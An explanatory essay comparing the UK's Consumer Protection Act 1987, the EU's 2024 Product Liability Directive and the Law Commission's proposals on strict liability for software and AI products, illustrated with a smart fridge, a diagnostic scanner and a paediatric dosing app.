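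In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's work. Alexander Martin's *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* reports that the promise took up one bullet point in a 166-page document. A new definition of "product" would not be enough to make software companies liable for such breaches. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, but most of the loss from such an attack is lost business, which the 1987 Act does not cover.

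### Arguments for and against the change

The consultation is still open, and much of the argument so far has been private. The Law Commission promised in its *Initial Scoping Questionnaire* (2025) not to quote or attribute the early responses, hoping people would be frank.

The simplest argument for treating software as a product is that the same program can do the same harm however it is delivered. The Law Commission adds that the 1987 Act was meant to help consumers who know much less than the producer about how a product works. That gap is at least as great for AI as for a simple physical product like a kettle. The Commission also argues that clear rules help insurers price the risk, which should make businesses more willing to use the technology.

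In *Is social media a defective product?*, the barrister Harry Lambert goes beyond ordinary software and argues for treating social media platforms as products that can cause personal injury. According to the New Law Journal's *Platforms on trial* (2025), he rejects the idea that they merely carry "pure information" and describes them as engineered environments with foreseeable risks, especially for children. His argument is about the 1987 Act as it stands, so if he is right, claimants may not need to wait for Parliament to change the law. However, the Taskforce's view of pure software suggests they would have a difficult case.

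The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) also wants UK rules to stay close to the EU's. In response to an earlier consultation, it argued that most manufacturers will follow EU standards anyway because the EU is a much larger market, and that a separate British regime would burden both businesses and consumers.

Freshfields, a law firm that advises large companies, argued for caution in *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*. It told the Law Commission that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would be costly for companies and put off investors. This warning is about reform in general and gives no reason to keep software outside the 1987 Act. In an earlier article, Freshfields complained that the EU had gone much further than it needed to if the aim was only to include software. The firm therefore seems to object mainly to the changes that came with the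 new definition, such as easier proof for claimants.

A more basic difficulty is that a diagnostic program does work that a person used to do. A patient receives nothing if a careful radiologist misses a tumour, but if a program misses the same tumour, its developer might have to pay despite having taken every reasonable care. That could discourage companies from selling a program that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists. The patient would still have to prove that the program was defective, but it is unclear whether people are entitled to expect it to match an average radiologist or the best program on the market.

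Mindy Duffourc, of Maastricht University, sees this as a problem with the concept of a defect. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), she argues that courts traditionally look for a fixed condition in a product, such as a crack, whereas AI exhibits "behavior". Product liability has no standards for the behaviour of products, although the law of fault has them for the behaviour of people and companies. She also gives a reason not to leave the definition of a product to judges: American courts have classified the same online gambling app as a product in one state but not in another. England and Wales share a single court system, so such a split would end sooner, but someone would have to pay for the appeal that settled it.

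## How a strict liability claim works in the UK and in the EU

Suppose a manufacturer supplies a smart fridge to a shop in January 2027, and a woman buys it later that month. In 2036 the manufacturer sends the fridge a software update over the internet. In March 2037 the fridge overheats and burns down her house. She cannot tell whether anyone was careless, so she would prefer to rely on strict liability.

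The table compares her position under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, the European Union's 2024 Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) and the Law Commission's provisional proposals.

| Step | 1987 Act | 2024 Directive | Proposed UK reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Manufacturer, own-brand seller, importer; a supplier that fails to identify one of them | The same, plus authorised representatives, fulfilment companies, some online platforms, and anyone who substantially modifies the product | Adds fulfilment companies, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives |
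| Defect | Less safe than people generally are entitled to expect | The same, or less safe than the law requires | A clearer and more structured test |
| Proof | Claimant proves defect, damage and causation | The same, with disclosure and rebuttable presumptions to help | Rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism |
| Losses | Death, personal injury, and damage to private property above £275 | Death, personal injury, property not used exclusively for work, and non-professional data | Adds mixed-use property and data, with new rules on psychiatric harm |
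| Defences | Include a defect that arose after supply, and one that nobody could have discovered | Similar, but narrower while the manufacturer controls the software | Keeps the existing defences, updated for digital products |
| Time limits | Three years from knowledge; ten-year long-stop | The same, but ten new years after a substantial modification, and 25 years for latent injury | The same two changes to the long-stop |

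### Defendants

The manufacturer is the obvious defendant in both systems. A company that sells the fridge under its own brand is also liable, as is the importer if the fridge came from abroad. The owner can recover her full loss from any one of them, and the fridge's terms and conditions cannot exclude that liability.

This scheme is harder to apply to a software update from abroad. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers asked whether a consumer who downloads one might be its importer. Under the 1987 Act she would not be, because an importer must bring in a product to supply it to others in the course of business. The update may therefore have no importer.

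The 2024 Directive lets her sue more parties. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its authorised representative in the EU. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, she can sue a fulfilment company, which is a business that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if an ordinary consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

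The directive also covers companies that make software components, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A company that retrains a diagnostic model for a new purpose could therefore become its manufacturer. A private hospital that builds a tool for its own use could also count as a manufacturer, whereas under the 1987 Act it could argue that it had never supplied the tool to anyone. An injured person can sue a small software supplier even if the manufacturer has agreed not to recover its losses from that supplier.

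### Updates and systems that keep learning

Under the 1987 Act, a court judges a product's safety by what people were entitled to expect when the producer supplied it. The producer also has a defence if it shows that the defect did not exist at that time. If the fridge was safe in 2027 and the 2036 update made it dangerous, the manufacturer has a good defence. The owner could argue that the fridge was defective from the start, because a safe design would not have let a bad update switch off its temperature cut-out. She could also argue that the update was itself a defective product, but that conflicts with the Taskforce's view of pure software.

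The 2024 Directive largely removes this defence for software. Article 7 tells courts to consider the time when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than the sale. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates, and also if it merely has the ability to supply them. Under Article 11, it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was one of the following and was within its control:

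- a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product.

The manufacturer would therefore be responsible for the bad update. It would also be responsible if it learned in 2031 that hackers could disable the cut-out and sent no fix. According to the recitals, it would not be liable if it sent the fix and the owner failed to install it. The directive does not say whether a company can end its control by announcing that it no longer supports a product. If the company could still send an update, a claimant would argue that it still had control.

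A fridge might also become dangerous without an update. Suppose its AI learns to run the compressor hard at night, when electricity is cheap, and this overheats the motor after several years. Article 7 requires the court to take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An English claimant could reach a similar result by arguing that the fridge already had the capacity to learn dangerous behaviour in 2027, but she would have no such wording to rely on.

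In both the UK and the EU, a later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective. This matters for AI because a better model may appear every few months.

### Getting the evidence

The Taskforce's draft gave the example of a fridge that catches fire. According to the Taskforce, the owner needs to show only that the fridge was defective, whether the AI or a faulty capacitor started the fire. The Taskforce also predicted in the draft that AI would not make such claims any harder to resolve, a passage that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers criticised. In Ide v ATB Sales (2008), an English case that supports the basic point, the Court of Appeal held that the rider of a mountain bike with a broken handlebar did not have to explain how the handlebar came to be defective.

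The association thought the example made strict liability claims look too easy. The fridge's owner might have to rule out a faulty extension cord. She would need evidence before deciding whether to sue, and although she would have the fridge or its remains, she would probably not have the software. The manufacturer could also afford experts to blame the AI chip, leaving her to pursue a chip maker that was probably abroad.

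The argument about the chip seems weaker than the others, since the 1987 Act makes the fridge's manufacturer liable if a component makes the fridge unsafe. The argument about access to software is much stronger. If the manufacturer says the fridge was safe until 2036, the owner can hardly test that without the old and new versions of the software.

Under Article 9 of the 2024 Directive, once she has started a claim and presented enough facts and evidence to make it plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be more useful to her than millions of lines of code. The manufacturer can ask for evidence from her too, such as the remains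 of the extension cord.

But Article 9 applies only to people already claiming compensation in court. Disclosure before then still depends on national law, whereas the withdrawn AI Liability proposal would have let a person ask for evidence about a high-risk system before suing. The directive therefore does not fully resolve the association's concern about deciding whether to bring a case.

### The presumptions

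The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 helps her with rebuttable presumptions:

- **Failure to disclose.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not hand over relevant evidence that Article 9 requires it to disclose.
- **Breach of safety law.** The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered.
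- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- **Typical damage.** The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** The court presumes a defect, causation or both if, despite disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She must also show that what she is trying to prove is likely.

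A fridge that bursts into flames in a kitchen has obviously malfunctioned, so the owner would not need to find the error in the code. She would still have to show that the fire began in the fridge, and the defendant could argue that it began in the extension cord.

A patient whose tumour a scanner missed would find this harder. Even a good scanner misses some tumours, so one miss is not an obvious malfunction. Unless the developer had withheld evidence or broken a safety rule, she would have to rely on the excessive difficulty of proving her case. According to the recitals, a court can accept that the difficulty is excessive without the claimant having to explain the AI system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove.

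It is less clear how much she would gain from the presumption after that. English courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not. If "likely" in Article 10 means the same, a claimant who met the condition in an English court would have proved her case without any presumption. The presumption would make more difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. It would help everywhere if courts read "likely" as less than probable, but the directive does not define the word.

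This matters for the UK because the Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. If the UK copied the EU's wording, English claimants might gain little from it. The proposed presumption also covers only defect, whereas Article 10 can allow causation to be presumed too. A patient in England might therefore benefit from a presumption that the scanner was defective and still lose because she could not prove that a better one would have found her tumour.

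The name "risk-sharing" suggests that the court could divide a loss between the parties when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, if there was a 40 per cent chance that the scanner was defective, a patient with a loss of £100,000 might receive £40,000, whereas she would receive nothing under the ordinary rule. Such a rule would suit opaque systems better than an all-or-nothing presumption, but it would also make some producers pay for products that were not defective. Much would depend on the meaning of "exceptional", because if most AI systems are hard to examine, a defendant could argue that the claimant's difficulty is ordinary.

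In December 2025 Freshfields expected UK reform to move towards a regime friendlier to claimants, like the EU's. The Law Commission has moved in that direction on the rules of proof, although its presumption looks narrower than the EU's.

### Losses

Both systems cover damage to the owner's house but not to the fridge itself. The 2024 Directive would also cover a laptop that she used mostly for work but sometimes for family films, because it excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. The 1987 Act would not, because it requires her to have intended the laptop mainly for private use. If the fire destroyed her family photographs, the directive would also cover the loss of that data. The Law Commission proposes compensation for mixed-use property and for data, which would bring the UK close to the EU's position.

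The directive expressly covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. The 1987 Act already defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, but the Law Commission wants a new framework for psychiatric harm.

Neither strict liability regime covers pure economic loss. If an AI tax program makes a mistake and its user has to pay a £5,000 penalty, she cannot recover the money under either the 1987 Act or the 2024 Directive. Earnings lost because of an injury are recoverable as part of the damages for that injury. The Law Commission's main proposals do not extend strict liability to pure economic loss, so people who lose money because of faulty financial software would still have to rely on contract or negligence.

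### The development risks defence

A producer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development risks defence, or sometimes the state-of-the-art defence.

The wording differs slightly. Under the 1987 Act, the test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". Under the 2024 Directive, as under the 1985 one, the test is whether the objective state of knowledge allowed the defect to be discovered at all, which sounds harder for a producer to satisfy. The European Commission took the UK to the Court of Justice over the Act's wording and lost in 1997, because it had not shown that British courts would apply the Act in a way that conflicted with the 1985 Directive.

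When the knowledge existed matters more for AI. Under the 1987 Act, what matters is what was known when the producer supplied the product. The 2024 Directive also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers discovered in 2030 how to detect a dangerous fault in the fridge's software, a manufacturer that could still send updates would struggle under the Directive to rely on the fact that nobody could detect the fault in 2027.

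A v National Blood Authority (2001) suggests that a developer would often fail if it argued that no test could have revealed how its model would respond to one unusual scan. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when the blood service knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The High Court held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. On that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a chatbot's invented medical advice by saying that nobody could have predicted it, because it is well known that chatbots sometimes invent things. The defence would be more useful for a kind of failure that researchers had never seen.

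EU countries may keep existing laws that deny producers this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg had such laws under the 1985 directive. EU countries may also remove the defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. In the UK, the Law Commission proposes to keep the defence along with the other existing ones.

### The ten-year limit

The owner of the fridge has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But the long-stop, which ends ten years after the fridge was supplied, expired in January 2037, two months before the fire. She has therefore lost her claim under the 1987 Act, and also under the 2024 Directive unless the update restarted the ten-year period.

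If the fire had happened in November 2036, the manufacturer could still have argued in England that the fridge was safe when it was sold. That argument would have failed in the EU because the manufacturer controlled the update.

For a fire in March 2037, an EU court would have to decide whether the update was a "substantial modification". If it was, a new ten-year period began when the modified fridge went into service in 2036, and the owner has until 2046 to claim. EU or national product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they set no threshold, the update qualifies only if it changed the fridge's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also created a new hazard, changed the nature of the hazard or increased the risk.

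An update that turned the fridge into a controller for the home's solar battery would probably qualify. A routine security fix that accidentally disabled the temperature cut-out might not, because it was not meant to change what the fridge did. The owner's rights oddly depend on this distinction, even though either update could burn down her house. A manufacturer could also make a new ten-year period less likely by foreseeing more changes in its first risk assessment.

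She might argue instead that the update was itself a product, with its own ten-year period starting in 2036. The directive does treat software as a product. But a court might reject the argument because the special rule for substantial modifications would hardly matter for software if every update started a new ten-year period.

The 1987 Act has no rule about updates. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether repeated updates to a product cause difficulties with the long-stop, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers asked the Taskforce when time would start to run. The Law Commission now proposes to restart the period after a producer substantially modifies a product. That change may come too late for this fridge, because Parliament is unlikely to act before 2027 and a new Act might apply only to products supplied after it came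 into force.

Both the directive and the Law Commission's proposals allow 25 years for latent harm, such as a cancer that appears 15 years after a faulty machine gave a patient too much radiation. The 25-year period does not help the owner, because the fire did its damage at once. She could still claim in negligence if she could prove the manufacturer had been careless with the update. In England she would normally have six years from the fire to bring that claim.

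### A dosing app

The product could also be an app instead of a fridge. Parents download it to calculate their daughter's paracetamol dose. She weighs 20 kilograms, so at 15 milligrams per kilogram each dose should be 300 milligrams. After an update, the app misplaces the decimal point and displays a dose of 3,000 milligrams. The parents follow it for a day, and she suffers liver damage.

In England she probably has no claim under the 1987 Act, which Mills & Reeve say covers only defective tangible products. She would have to prove that the developer was negligent, for example by releasing the update without testing it.

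In the EU the app is a product and its developer is the manufacturer. A tenfold error in a simple calculation looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect if the claimant showed that the error had caused her injury. Liver damage is typical of a paracetamol overdose, which would help her to show that link. The developer could not rely on the app having been accurate before the update. Article 13 does not allow a reduction in damages for the conduct of third parties, so the developer could not pay her less on the ground that her parents should have noticed the mistake.

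She might still struggle to find someone to claim against. If the developer is outside the EU and supplies the app directly, there may be no importer, and there would be no fulfilment company because those handle only physical goods. The app store would be liable only in the narrow circumstances that apply to online marketplaces. The start of the long-stop period is also uncertain for an app that changes every few weeks, because the directive does not specify whether time runs from the app's first release or from each user's download.

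### Where the directive applies

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, as the directive did until the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Under the original wording, neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products placed on the market on 9 December, because the old rules applied before that date and the new ones after it.

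A product reaches the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU, which may be well before a customer buys it. If the manufacturer had delivered the fridge to the shop in November 2026, the old rules would have applied even though the owner bought it in January.

If a member state misses the 9 December 2026 deadline for passing laws to implement the directive, an injured person there cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for its delay. Once passed, the member states' laws should be very similar, because Article 3 forbids them to give claimants more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive says otherwise.

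Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on trade with Northern Ireland. These rules include the 1985 directive and the legislation that replaces it. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, Northern Ireland will implement the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026. A girl in Belfast harmed by the dosing app should then be able to bring a strict liability claim that a girl in Liverpool could not.
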